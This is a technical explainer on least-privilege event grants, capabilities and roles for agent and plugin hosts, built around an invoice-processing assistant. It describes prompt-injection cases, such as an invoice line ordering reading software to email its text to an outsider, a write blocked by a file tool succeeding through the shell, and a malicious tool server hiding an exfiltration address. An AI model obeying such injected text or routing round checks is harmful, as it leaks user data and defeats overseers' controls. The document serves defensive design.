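# Least-privilege event grants for software modules: how to set them and what they guarantee

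## What an event grant is

An event grant is a finite list of the kinds of message that one part of a computer program may send. Someone responsible for the program sets the list before that part is added, and the part cannot add to the list afterwards. For example, if the part that reads invoices has a grant with two entries, it can send only those two kinds of message, even if its code is buggy or malicious, provided that the surrounding program checks its messages correctly.

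Event grants are a form of access control, the branch of computer security that deals with which people and programs may use which things. They are closely related to capabilities, which are unforgeable references that carry the right to use what they name, and to roles, which are named sets of permissions. Event grants suit programs with parts that nobody has much reason to trust, such as a part that an automated agent wrote an hour ago, or one containing a language model whose behaviour depends on whatever text it read last. Reading the code of such a part isn't enough to predict what it will do, but its grant is a list that anyone can read and may be only two entries long.

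### Modules, events and the host

A module is a separately built part of a program, such as a plugin, a tool or a piece of agent-written code. By itself, it can only calculate. To read a mailbox or write to a ledger, it has to send a message to the host, the trusted program that loaded it, and the host does the work. This message is called an event, though some systems call it an effect, directive or operation. Modules also send events to each other through the host.

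Every event has a kind and some arguments. For an email, the kind might be MailSend, and the arguments are the address, subject line and text. An event grant specifies only kinds. A module with MailSend in its grant may send email to anyone unless the host also applies a scope, which is a condition on the arguments, such as a list of allowed recipients.

Before a module can run, the host has to connect it to real functions, a step called linking. WebAssembly, a compact format for shipping compiled code to browsers and servers, works this way. W3C's *WebAssembly JavaScript Interface*, the web standard for using such modules from JavaScript, includes a sample module that names two outside functions, import1 and import2, and calls import1 as soon as it starts. The module contains no code for either function. Whoever loads it supplies both, so import1 might print a line or delete a file, and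 the module's author can't control which. *Embedding*, a chapter of the WebAssembly specification, calls the software that joins a module to its surroundings the "embedder". In a browser, the embedder is part of the host.

According to WebAssembly's *Security*, a module must declare every function it can reach, with its type, when it loads. The host can therefore compare the complete list of names with a grant before any of the module's code runs. The module also runs in a sandbox, an enclosed region of the machine that it can leave only through functions the host supplies. Without the sandbox, the comparison would be of little use, because a module could keep to its list and still write to the disk another way.

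### Ambient authority

Most software instead inherits its permissions from the user who starts it. On Linux or Windows, a program can reach any file, network connection or setting that the user can reach. A plugin that only formats dates can open the payroll files if an accountant runs it. Power that code has merely because of the account it runs under is called ambient authority.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". It compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone permitted to enter. Its example is open(), the function a Unix program calls to open a file. The program names the file but presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails. Nothing in the call shows whether the program was meant to open that file or was tricked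 into opening it.

WASI, a set of standard interfaces that connect WebAssembly code to files, clocks and networks, starts from the opposite default. According to WASI's *Security*, a module begins with no access to the outside world and gets only what the host grants. In version P2, each kind of access is a separate import, and the host links only the imports it has granted. A component without a network import cannot open a connection, even if the host can. The older version, P1, is harder to inspect. A module may import the function that reads files but have no file to read, because the host limits access by choosing which open files to pass to it at the start. How much a list of imports reveals about a module's access therefore depends on how the interface divides that access into imports, and the same is true of a list of event kinds.

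### How an agent acts, and how text can redirect it

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It has no other effect. To make an agent, a program runs the model in a loop and acts on its output, usually through tool calls.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explains in *How tool use works* that the application's developer specifies which operations are available and the shape of their inputs and outputs. The model sends a structured request for one of them. The application's code runs the operation (for some tools Anthropic's servers do it), and the result goes back into the conversation. In an example from OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application looks up the temperature in Paris, finds that it is 25 degrees, and sends the model this answer along with the tool's definition, the user's original question and the model's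 own request. The model uses all of this to write a sentence for the user.

A tool call is thus effectively an event. The tool's name is the event kind, its inputs are the arguments, and the application is the host. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single standard, the Model Context Protocol.

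The developer's instructions, the user's request, tool output and file contents all reach the same model, and Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ring-0 by Default* that the model cannot tell them apart. If a web page or an email contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may follow it, which is called prompt injection. Inboxes are especially exposed because any stranger can put text there. An agent that follows such an order acts with the user's permissions, so Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way for outsiders to bypass authorization. Better training may make a model harder to fool, but the system would still lack a check on whether the user has authorized this action at this moment.

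Li and colleagues searched today's agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms described in operating-system textbooks. They found 11 with their protection intact and 65 missing altogether. These labels are their own judgements, based mostly on documentation, source code and earlier research. When they tested 25 of the mechanisms on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), they changed two verdicts from "missing" to "degraded", so the labels seem fair, if a little severe. They tested whether protections hold and did not estimate how often real attacks succeed.

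The coding agents checked access inside individual tools, so when the file tool blocked a write, the same write succeeded through the shell, the tool that runs typed commands. A rule in the model's instructions, such as "Do not touch the payroll folder", works no better, because it is just more text in the model's input, and a persuasive enough document can override it. Li and colleagues conclude that the check has to be outside the model, in code that the model's output cannot bypass or alter.

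### The principles behind it

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for systems in which many people's programs share one machine. Event grants rely on three of them.

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Least privilege also shortens investigations. If an email goes out that should not have, only modules with MailSend in their grants can have sent it, so the investigator does not need to check the others.

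An event grant is a list of the kinds of event a module is permitted to send. It follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, which is the rule "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Saltzer and Schroeder defend this rule by considering what happens when someone makes a mistake. If a list of permitted kinds omits one the module needs, the module stops working, its users complain, and the author fixes the list. If a list of forbidden kinds omits one that should be there, the module keeps working and nobody notices the mistake. Because a grant lists what is permitted, if the host's developers add a new kind of event next year, no existing module may send it until someone decides otherwise.

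Complete mediation requires that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority". The write that went through the shell clearly violated this principle. The principle also requires a host to have a reliable way of telling which module sent each event, without relying on the module to identify itself. The host's designers should be wary of caching check results to save time, since permissions may have changed since the check. A host that compares a module's imports with its grant only once, at linking, relies on a cached result for as long as the module runs. This is safe as long as the grant cannot change during the run and the module cannot acquire new functions.

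More recent guidance calls for limits that adjust to the agent's task, which an event grant does not provide. Least privilege is the first of ten principles in a report on managing agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from an international meeting on AI safety in May. The report defines the minimum relative to the agent's current task and requires the limits to adjust "as the task evolves". An agent needs explicit authorization for any wider privileges and should not simply inherit them from what it received at deployment.

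An event grant satisfies the demand about widening because it never widens by itself, but it does not narrow by itself either. A module that may post to the ledger may do so at any hour, even on a day when no invoice has come. It is probably better to keep the fixed list as a ceiling and have the host set narrower limits for each task than to replace the list with permissions worked out afresh each time. A host that can only narrow a module's permissions may narrow them wrongly and cause some work to fail, but a host that can also widen them to match what the task seems to require could be tricked by a hostile email into granting too much.

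### The invoice assistant

Take a small company that receives its suppliers' invoices by email. It has a program that reads them, enters them in the accounts and tells the staff what is due. The program consists of a host and four modules. Inbox collects the mail. Extractor uses a language model to find the supplier, the amount and the due date. Bookkeeper keeps the ledger, and Notifier writes to the staff. The host recognises nine kinds of event, and these are the grants:

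| Event kind | Inbox | Extractor | Bookkeeper | Notifier | What the host does with the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MailRead | yes | | | | fetches messages from the mailbox |
| TextReady | yes | | | | delivers the text to Extractor |
| ModelCall | | yes | | | sends a prompt to the language model |
| InvoiceFound | | yes | | | delivers the details to Bookkeeper |
| LedgerRead | | | yes | | looks up entries in the ledger |
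| LedgerPost | | | yes | | adds an entry to the ledger |
| PaymentNoted | | | yes | | delivers the notice to Notifier |
| MailSend | | | | yes | sends an email |
| HttpGet | | | | | fetches a web page |

Eight of the 36 cells are filled. Three of the event kinds (TextReady, InvoiceFound and PaymentNoted) pass information from one module to the next, and the other six request effects outside the program from the host. No module is granted HttpGet. The host can fetch web pages, perhaps because another program uses the host too, but handling an invoice doesn't require fetching one, and a web request can send company data out in its address.

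Normally, when a supplier's invoice arrives, Inbox emits MailRead to fetch it. Inbox then emits TextReady with the message text, and the host delivers this event to Extractor. Extractor emits ModelCall with the text and an instruction to pick out the details. When the model replies, Extractor emits InvoiceFound. Bookkeeper uses LedgerRead to check that the invoice is not a duplicate, LedgerPost to enter it, and PaymentNoted to pass on the amount and due date. Notifier then emits MailSend to tell someone in accounts that there is a bill to pay.

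Suppose an invoice contains an extra line in small print telling any software that reads it to email a copy of the text to an address outside the company. Inbox passes the text on, and Extractor puts it into a ModelCall. The model treats the line as an instruction, and its reply includes a request to send mail. If Extractor's code acts on the reply, it emits a MailSend event. The host checks Extractor's grant, finds no MailSend, and refuses to send the mail. It does this without reading the invoice or checking whether the model was fooled, and it would also refuse if Extractor's programmer had written the module to send the mail maliciously. Where the host enforces grants at linking, Extractor never gets a function for sending mail, so its code cannot emit the event at all.

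If the company had built the same assistant as a single agent with tools for the mailbox, the ledger and outgoing mail, and no check between them, only the model's judgement could have stopped that line of small print from causing mail to be sent to the outside address. With the grants in place, the sender can at most get Extractor to do what it is allowed to do. That still includes emitting an InvoiceFound event with a false amount, which Bookkeeper may then enter in the ledger. A module's authority, meaning everything it can bring about directly or through other modules, can therefore extend beyond its row of permitted events.

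## Choosing between event grants, capabilities and roles

Turn the table of the invoice assistant's grants on its side, so that each module has a row, and the result is close to an access matrix. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, used this kind of table as an abstract model of the protection mechanisms of his day. A row stands for a subject, meaning a person or program that acts. A column stands for a resource, such as a file, and the cell where they meet lists what the subject may do to the resource. Without the events that only pass information between modules, the assistant's matrix is:

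| Subject | Supplier mailbox | Language model | Ledger | Outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | read | | | |
| Extractor | | query | | |
| Bookkeeper | | | read, post | |
| Notifier | | | | send |

Twelve of the sixteen cells are empty. On a computer with thousands of files, nearly all the cells would be empty, so real systems store only the filled ones, by column or by row.

### Columns and rows

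Storing the matrix by column gives every resource an access-control list. The ledger's list has one entry, which allows Bookkeeper to read and post. *Object Capabilities* (Heiser, 2025), a set of university lecture slides, shows the usual check as a short program. The program allows every request from the administrator's account. For any other requester, it searches the list in order and applies the first entry that covers both the requester and the requested action, which either allows or forbids the action. If no entry covers both, the program denies the request.

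Storing the access matrix by row gives each subject a capability list, or C-list. Bookkeeper's list contains the ledger, with the rights to read and post. A capability list directly shows someone about to install a stranger's module what that module can reach. With access-control lists, they would have to search the list for every resource on the machine. An access-control list is more useful to an auditor who wants to know who can change the ledger.

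An access-control list also has to name every subject, and someone has to update the names as subjects come and go. Miller and colleagues explain that such lists therefore usually name user accounts, which change rarely. In 2003 they knew of no implementation that treated individual running programs as separate subjects. On an ordinary office computer, the assistant's four modules would all run under the accountant's user account and share her entry on every list. The company could create an account for each module, but two copies of Extractor working on different suppliers' invoices would still have the same rights.

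### Object capabilities

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed capabilities in 1966. In their design, every process (a running program) has a pointer to its own list of capabilities, each of which names one object and the rights to it. Mark Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, develops the idea for programs made of objects, which are bundles of data with the code that works on them. In this object-capability model, a reference to an object is the capability. Code that holds the reference can send the object messages, and no code can make up a reference it doesn't have.

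An object can get a reference in only four ways, and the invoice assistant would use all of them. The host has a reference to the ledger when the program starts (initial conditions). When the host creates Bookkeeper, it gets the only reference to Bookkeeper (parenthood) and can build the ledger reference into Bookkeeper (endowment). Later the host, which has references to both Bookkeeper and Notifier, can send Bookkeeper a reference to Notifier (introduction).

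Because an introduction needs someone who already has both references, rights can spread only along existing connections. Miller and colleagues use this rule to answer critics who believed that capabilities inevitably leak. In 1984 Boebert, the most influential of these critics, described an attack involving two programs, only one of which may read secrets, and ordinary memory that both can read. The program without access to secrets puts its capability to write to the ordinary memory in that memory. The other program reads the capability and uses it to copy secrets into the ordinary memory, where the first program can read them. The attack works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data, and most capability systems, including the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS, keep capabilities separate from data.

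The invoice assistant would need the same precaution. Bookkeeper has to send messages to Notifier, so it could also send the ledger reference unless the host gives it a channel that carries only text and numbers. Event grants avoid this problem because events carry only data, and a module cannot hand over an entry in its grant.

Nobody can remove a reference that Bookkeeper already holds, so a host that may need to take a capability back should give Bookkeeper a reference to a forwarder, a small object that passes each message on to the ledger. When the host turns the forwarder off, Bookkeeper's reference stops working, as does any copy that Bookkeeper gave away. The forwarder can also inspect messages and, for example, reject any posting above 5,000 euros. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro blame the supposed proofs that capability systems cannot withdraw access on analyses that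 considered only the arrangement of references. Such analyses overlook this method because it depends on how the forwarder behaves.

A list of references, like a list of event kinds, does not show everything that its holder can bring about. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (Koepe, 2019) illustrates this with four small objects. Object *a* contains a number. Object *b* has a reference to *a* and a method that adds one to the number. Object *d* has a reference only to *b*, but it can change the number by calling *b*'s method, so it has authority over *a* without permission to use it. Object *c* has a reference to *a*, but its method does nothing, so it has permission without authority. Extractor is in the position of *d*, since it can change the ledger by sending Bookkeeper an invoice.

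The model also restricts which language features programmers can use. If two objects can both read and change a global variable, they can communicate without a reference, and the guarantee fails. In Java, for instance, programmers would have to avoid static variables, which all objects of a class share. Koepe attributes the model's limited use mostly to this inconvenience.

### Roles and attributes

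Capabilities and access-control lists both connect subjects to resources one by one, which becomes laborious in a large organisation. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) puts roles between users and permissions. Administrators attach permissions to a role, such as accounts clerk, and make users members of it. A role differs from an ordinary user group, which is only a set of users, because it also includes a set of permissions.

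Under role-based control, a user can switch on different roles in each session. An accountant who also administers the computers can leave her administrator role off while she handles invoices, and a program she starts in that session will not have the administrator's permissions. The model also allows constraints, such as a rule that nobody may be both purchasing manager and accounts payable manager. According to *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference* (1999), the more direct links between users and permissions an organisation manages, the greater the risk that people keep rights they should have lost. Role-based control has no such links, so when someone changes jobs, an administrator changes their roles and their permissions change accordingly.

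Roles add little for a single invoice assistant, because each of its four modules would need its own role. If the company runs a copy in each of 60 branches, however, it would have to maintain 240 separate grants. With four roles, it could correct all 60 Bookkeepers by editing one role. A mistake would spread just as easily. If an administrator adds MailSend to the bookkeeper role, 60 modules can send mail, although whoever approved them had checked that they couldn't. The company can avoid this by using the role as a template from which the host copies a module's grant at linking. Later edits to the role then take effect only when someone links the module again.

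Attribute-based control replaces lists with rules. A rule might allow a posting if the requester is a Bookkeeper module, the amount is below 5,000 euros and it is a working day. The host evaluates the rule at each request, using properties (attributes) of the requester, the resource and the circumstances. Rules can express limits that no list of event kinds can, but it is harder to tell in advance what they will permit, because the result may depend on the date or on a database entry that can change.

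The table compares the schemes as they work without additions, except where it mentions one.

| | Event grant | Access-control list | Object capabilities | Roles | Attribute rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry names | a kind of event | a user or program, on the resource's own list | one particular object | a set of permissions and its members | properties that a request must have |
| Who can pass a right on | nobody | anyone who may edit the resource's list | any holder, to objects it can send references to | administrators | whoever writes the rules or sets the attributes |
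| How to withdraw a right | link the module again with a shorter grant | delete the entry | stop the forwarder, if there is one | remove the member, or take the permission out of the role | change a rule or an attribute |
| Limits on arguments | none without a scope | which resource, but not what to write there | which objects, and more with a forwarder | depends on how narrowly administrators define permissions | yes |
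| What a reviewer can check before the module runs | every kind of event it may emit | its current entries, which may change | its first references and whom it can get others from | its roles' current permissions | the rules, but not always their results |

### The confused deputy

The choice between naming a kind of action and naming an object matters most when a module acts for someone else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The story, which is true except for inessential details, concerns a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run.

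1. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Any customer could run it and could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Tymshare wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so its staff made the compiler write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
3. To let it do so, they gave the compiler a licence to write to files in SYSX.
4. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL.
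5. A customer learned this name and told the compiler to put the debugging output in BILL.
6. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system saw the licence and agreed, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

The customer had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. It acted as a deputy for two parties, with some rights from Tymshare and some from the customer, and could not indicate which rights it was using for a given file. Hardy finds a fault in each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some customers might legitimately use it. If it refused only BILL, someone would have to change the compiler whenever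 another sensitive file appeared.

Tymshare then added a system call (a request from a program to the operating system) that let the compiler choose between its two sources of authority. Some applications soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file grew until Hardy's last written version contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to STAT from the start, and the customer would supply a reference to the file for the debugging output. The customer could not supply a reference to BILL because he has none. A reference both identifies a file and carries the right to it, so the identification and the right always come from the same source. With file names, anyone can type a name, and the operating system then has to look for a right that covers the file. Here it found the compiler's licence, which Tymshare had meant for another purpose.

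An event grant would not have protected the billing records. The compiler needs to write files, so its grant would include FileWrite, and the host would allow the write whether the file was STAT, a customer's own file or BILL. The host's designers could have protected BILL by defining separate kinds of event, such as StatWrite, which always writes to STAT, and DebugWrite, which uses the customer's rights. But this is much the same fix as Tymshare's system call, and it helps only with distinctions the designers anticipated.

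The invoice assistant could have the same flaw. Suppose the company lets suppliers mark an invoice for the attention of a particular employee. Extractor copies the employee's email address into InvoiceFound, Bookkeeper copies it into PaymentNoted, and Notifier sends its notice to that address. If a fraudster writes his own address on an invoice, Notifier sends him the internal notice. The grants allow all of these events. If the host instead gave Extractor references to the accounts staff's mailboxes, Extractor could pass on only one of those. No module could turn the fraudster's address into a reference, though he could still cause the notice to go to the wrong employee.

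### Are capabilities and lists equivalent?

Miller and colleagues argue that access-control lists and capability lists differ in who can change access rights. In the access-control systems they knew, someone with the power to edit a resource's list could change everybody's access to that resource. In capability systems, subjects manage the rights on their own lists. An access matrix doesn't show this difference, because it is a snapshot of the rights and leaves out the rules for changing them. Both kinds of list can hold the information in the matrix, but Miller and colleagues call the belief that this makes them interchangeable the Equivalence Myth.

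They also point out that the two kinds of list refer in opposite directions. An access-control list sits with the resource and refers to subjects, so a program needs a separate way to name the resource it wants. An entry in a capability list refers to the resource, so it can both name the resource and carry the right to it. They call this property, which would have protected BILL, "no designation without authority" and argue that no access-control list can have it.

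Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) turned this informal argument into a proof in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They devised a small programming language in which each memory location has an owner and a policy determines whose locations a piece of code may write to. They gave the language two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, code may hold any reference and is checked when it tries to write. Under the capability rules, code is checked as soon as it computes or receives a reference for writing, and the program stops if the policy does not allow that code to use the reference.

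The access-control rules permit every step that the capability rules permit, and some others. For example, a program might have the right to write to location 1 but not to location 2. The access-control rules let it store a reference to location 2 in location 1, because this doesn't write to location 2. The capability rules stop the program before it can form the reference. Neither set of rules lets code write to a location where the policy forbids it to write.

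Chander, Dean and Mitchell had proved in 2001 that access control and capabilities are equivalent. As Rajani and colleagues note, that proof treated capabilities as rows of the matrix and did not include the property that designation brings authority. The two proofs are compatible because capabilities are equivalent to access-control lists when they are only rows, but not when a reference always carries the right to use it. The 2016 proof also relies on a particular version of capabilities, in which the system checks every value against an explicit policy, somewhat as Firefox does when objects pass between websites. It applies less directly to other capability systems, which have no such policy and let a program use any reference it obtains.

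The other main result of Rajani and colleagues matters more for choosing a scheme, because it shows that capabilities do not prevent all confused-deputy attacks. They count a program as safe if, for every sensitive location, either the attacker cannot affect the final value or the attacker could have written that value there directly. Capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker chooses the location, as at Tymshare, but not those in which the deputy already has the right reference and the attacker influences what it writes. In the simplest example, a trusted program copies a value from a location the attacker controls into one he doesn't. In another, the attacker sets a yes-or-no value that determines whether the program writes 41 or 42.

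Capabilities do not stop a false amount on an invoice, which works the same way as the copied value. Bookkeeper uses its own reference to the correct ledger, and only the number comes from the fraudster. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack if trusted code never starts with a reference to a sensitive location and cannot find one in memory. They admit that this condition makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. In the invoice assistant, it would leave Bookkeeper with no access to the ledger.

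Their alternative is to track where values come from. The system labels each value by the least trusted source that influenced it, and blocks any write of a low-labelled value to a sensitive location. If the labels also account for values that only affect which branch of the program runs, this stops all confused-deputy attacks in their language, without the impractical condition. It also stops some harmless programs. Since every invoice comes from outside the company, the system would keep them all out of the ledger. The programmer would have to mark the posting as an intended exception, and it would be sensible to do this only after a person or a comparison with the purchase order had confirmed the amount.

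### Which scheme to choose

An event grant is best understood as a row of the access matrix that stays fixed while the module runs. Although people often call such a list a set of capabilities, an entry such as MailSend does not name an object. It is more like a POSIX capability, one of a fixed set of flags into which Linux divides the administrator's powers. For example, the flag CAP_CHOWN lets a program change the owner of any file on the system. Miller and colleagues argue that such flags cannot provide least privilege on their own, because files are created and deleted while the set of flags stays the same, so no flag can refer to one particular file.

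Their objection also applies to event grants, but how serious it is depends on how much each event kind covers. The company has only one ledger, so LedgerPost is almost as specific as a reference to that ledger, but MailSend covers every email address.

An event grant is probably the best starting point for an untrusted module that needs only a few kinds of effect, such as an Extractor that an agent has just written. The grant is quick to review and needs a sandbox but no special programming language.

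Object capabilities are the better choice if a module works on different objects in each job or acts for several people with different rights. For example, a module that files documents for many customers should receive a reference to one customer's folder with each job. The company then needs a language or runtime that prevents modules from forging references or sharing variables. Unless the compiler tracks capabilities in types, a reviewer also has to follow references through the program to find out what a module might eventually obtain.

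Access-control lists suit long-lived resources that a known set of people share, such as the ledger. Roles are useful when many people, or many copies of the same module, often change jobs or locations. Attribute rules are worth their complexity when the decision depends on something that changes from one request to the next, such as an amount or a date.

For the invoice assistant, a combination seems best. Roles would determine which employees may install modules and edit their grants. Each module would have an event grant, and MailSend would accept only mailbox references issued by the host, not typed addresses. Hardy warns that in some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms, the combined disadvantages outweighed the gains. At Tymshare, however, a write succeeded if either of the compiler's two sources of authority allowed it, whereas here an email goes out only if Notifier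 has both MailSend in its grant and a reference to the recipient. A mistake in one therefore leaves the other's protection in place. The drawback is that either check can block a legitimate email, and someone has to find out which one did.

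## Writing the list of event kinds

Before anyone can set a grant, the host's developers must list the event kinds that grants may contain. They sort everything a module might ask the host to do into a finite number of kinds, and how they sort it limits every later grant.

A module's grant G is a subset of the list K. The host allows an event e exactly when kind(e) is in G, so it allows a module either all events of a kind or none of them. The invoice assistant's list has nine kinds, so each module has 2⁹ = 512 possible grants. None of them allows a payment reminder to a colleague but refuses an email that sends the whole ledger to a stranger, because both are MailSend. To treat them differently, the developers have to split MailSend into narrower kinds or make the host check the event's arguments.

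*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes the same limit for monitors in general, meaning programs that allow or block each event before it takes effect. If a monitor cannot distinguish two sequences of events, it cannot enforce a rule that permits one and forbids the other. The paper's example is an agent that tests websites for security holes. Its monitor can detect which server a request goes to and whether the request fetches a page (GET) or submits data (POST), but not which page. The monitor therefore cannot allow the agent to fetch /users while blocking it from fetching /admin on the same server.

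The kinds of event a host can recognise also depend on where it intercepts them. To fetch a web page, a program looks up the server's address, opens a connection and sets up encryption before it sends the request. David and colleagues treat all this as one event. A host that intercepted each step would need a kind for each, and every module that fetches pages would need all of them in its grant. A host that intercepts events in the operating system's kernel, after encryption, cannot tell GET from POST, so there is no point in listing them as separate kinds.

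### What makes a good kind

A good event kind has one effect. LedgerPost, for example, adds an entry to the ledger. If the host's developers later made the same function email each new entry to the auditor, every module with LedgerPost could cause mail to be sent, even if its grant doesn't contain MailSend. *ToolFence* (2026), a design for a guard that checks agents' tool calls, uses effect labels such as READ, COMMUNICATION, FINANCIAL and DELETE. Developers could try applying such labels to their own list. A kind that needs two labels should probably be split.

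A reviewer should also be able to tell what an event kind allows without reading the host's code. Kubernetes, a system for running programs on groups of computers, has a permission to create workloads, which in effect lets its holder start programs. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, anyone with this permission can start a program that reads the secrets in the same namespace (a division of the system) or runs under any service account there. The permission therefore includes the rights of all those accounts, which a reviewer could not tell from its name.

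The host's developers, not the module's author, should write the description that the reviewer reads. For this reason, *ToolFence* has two catalogues of tools. The agent reads one that may contain third-party descriptions, while the guard uses another that contains only reviewed names, inputs and effects. A misleading description may therefore change the agent's requests without affecting the guard's checks.

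Reading and writing should be separate kinds, because many modules only need to look something up. *Agentao* (2026), a program for running agents, gives each tool a read-only flag and has a mode that blocks every tool without one. This works only if the flags are right, and a tool's name can be misleading. In Kubernetes, the "get" permission on nodes/proxy sounds read-only, but it gives access to an interface that can run commands in every workload on a machine. Even a true read may send data out, as HttpGet can, so HttpGet and LedgerRead should not be merged into a single Read kind.

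### Catch-all kinds

The worst mistake is to include a kind that can do almost anything, such as "run command" or "send web request". Suppose the assistant's developers no longer want to add a kind for every new service, so they replace the six kinds that request outside effects with a single kind, Call. Its arguments specify the service and the operation. Each of the four modules needs at least one outside effect, so they all get Call.

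| Module | Outside effects before | Outside effects with Call | What it can newly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | 1 | 6 | query the model, read the ledger, post to it, send mail, fetch web pages |
| Extractor | 1 | 6 | read the mailbox, read the ledger, post to it, send mail, fetch web pages |
| Bookkeeper | 2 | 6 | read the mailbox, query the model, send mail, fetch web pages |
| Notifier | 1 | 6 | read the mailbox, query the model, read the ledger, post to it, fetch web pages |
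| Total | 5 | 24 | 19 additional combinations |

Every module can now cause every outside effect, including fetching web pages, which none of them could do before. The grants look slightly stricter only because they have seven entries in total instead of eight. If Extractor follows an instruction in an invoice to email a copy of the text to a stranger, the host finds Call in Extractor's grant and sends the email.

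Once a grant includes Call, its other entries no longer restrict anything important. Extractor had InvoiceFound so that its results would go through Bookkeeper, which checks for duplicates. With Call, Extractor can post to the ledger directly. Keeping the six specific kinds and adding Call for awkward cases would not help, because any module with Call could still produce all six effects. Removing MailSend from its grant, for example, would not stop it from sending mail. A reviewer should therefore look for catch-all kinds before reading the rest of a grant.

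The developers could make the host check which service each Call names. That would restore the old limits, but only by moving the list of kinds into the arguments, where it is harder to review.

### Three published lists

Researchers' lists of event kinds for agents differ greatly in how much they leave to the arguments. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, wrote one for servers that offer tools under the Model Context Protocol. They collected 16 uses of agents from research papers and matched the actions involved to Android's permissions. After comparing the result with macOS's permissions, they removed entries that made sense only on phones, merged similar ones, and added some for desktop computers, such as clipboard access. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose an operating system in which agents choose from named operations and cannot make ordinary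 system calls. They present it as a conceptual architecture and report no tests.

| | Bühler and colleagues | David and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the list | 18 capabilities | 3 effect classes | 28 operations in six families |
| Typical entry | network.client | NET | FetchJSON |
| Where the details are | a directory or web address, chosen when the server runs | typed fields in each event | the operation's name, and limits declared in a manifest |
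| Running programs | system.exec, for any command | EXEC, with the program's fingerprint and arguments | no general kind, only operations such as RunUnitTest |

Broad event kinds don't help a reviewer much if nearly every module needs them. Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers. 83.1 per cent of the manifests included network.client, which allows outgoing connections. 79.6 per cent included the right to read environment variables, the settings where programs often keep passwords. One developer objected that his server should get only the particular variables it used.

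AgentBound treats each manifest entry as an upper limit. When an agent first runs a server, the user must narrow the right to read files to a particular directory, and network.client to an exact web address. If the agent asks for something the manifest does not cover, AgentBound stops the run.

In one test, a malicious server disguised as a Google Maps tool assembled another machine's address from character codes, which made the address hard to spot in the code. The server legitimately needed network.client, so checking only event kinds would have allowed the connection. AgentBound blocked it because the user had allowed only maps.googleapis.com. The protection is a little coarser than "exact web address" suggests, because the firewall checks only the numerical addresses of permitted servers and so cannot confine a tool to particular pages.

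David and colleagues have only three classes, so they rely even more on details. A NET event has fields for the destination, port, protocol, method and size, and an FS event has fields for the file path and the type of access (read, write or execute). Their example contract lets the agent send GET requests and HEAD requests (which fetch only a page's headers) to one client's servers. Of the agent's six requests in the example, the monitor allows three and blocks a redirect to a different company's domain, a POST containing an attack, and an attempt to send the findings to an outsider. All six are NET events, so a grant that listed only kinds would have had to allow all six or none.

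Running programs is the hardest effect to divide up. Some of the servers in Bühler and colleagues' sample could make phone calls by sending commands to a connected Android phone. Their list puts this under system.exec, and few reviewers would guess that an entry for running commands includes phone calls. A list with system.exec on it can hardly be incomplete, since a program can do almost anything by running a command. Bühler and colleagues take it as evidence of completeness that the developers who replied to them reported no missing capability, but about three quarters of the 96 they asked did not reply.

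An EXEC event is more specific because it contains a hash of the program file, so a monitor can allow one program and refuse a different one with the same name. But if the allowed program is a shell, its arguments can be any command, and EXEC becomes a catch-all again unless the contract also limits the arguments.

Zhao and colleagues ban general execution, along with twelve Unix operations such as open, socket and fork. They also require the list to be "non-generalizable", meaning that its operations must never combine into something as powerful as a general system-call table. This test is stricter than examining each kind separately, and their own list may not pass it. ApplyPatch changes code and RunUnitTest runs it, so an agent with both could put any program into a test and run it. The system would have to run tests in a sandbox with no more access than the agent already has. Anyone writing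 such a list should look for pairs in which one kind stores text that another kind executes.

A combination of operations can also cause harm when each one does only what is expected. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent fetches data, has a model summarise it, and uploads the summary. This can leak data, and better names would not prevent it, because the agent may need all three operations for its work. Zhao and colleagues propose tracking where the data came from and asking a person to approve risky transfers.

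### Wildcards and long lists

A pattern such as Ledger*, which covers both LedgerRead and LedgerPost, saves time when writing a grant, but it also covers event kinds added later. If the host's developers add LedgerDelete next year, Bookkeeper will be able to emit it immediately, although nobody has decided that it should. A pattern therefore removes the fail-safe default, and Kubernetes advises against wildcards for this reason. A pattern can also be too broad from the start. If Inbox had Mail* so that it could read mail, it could also send mail.

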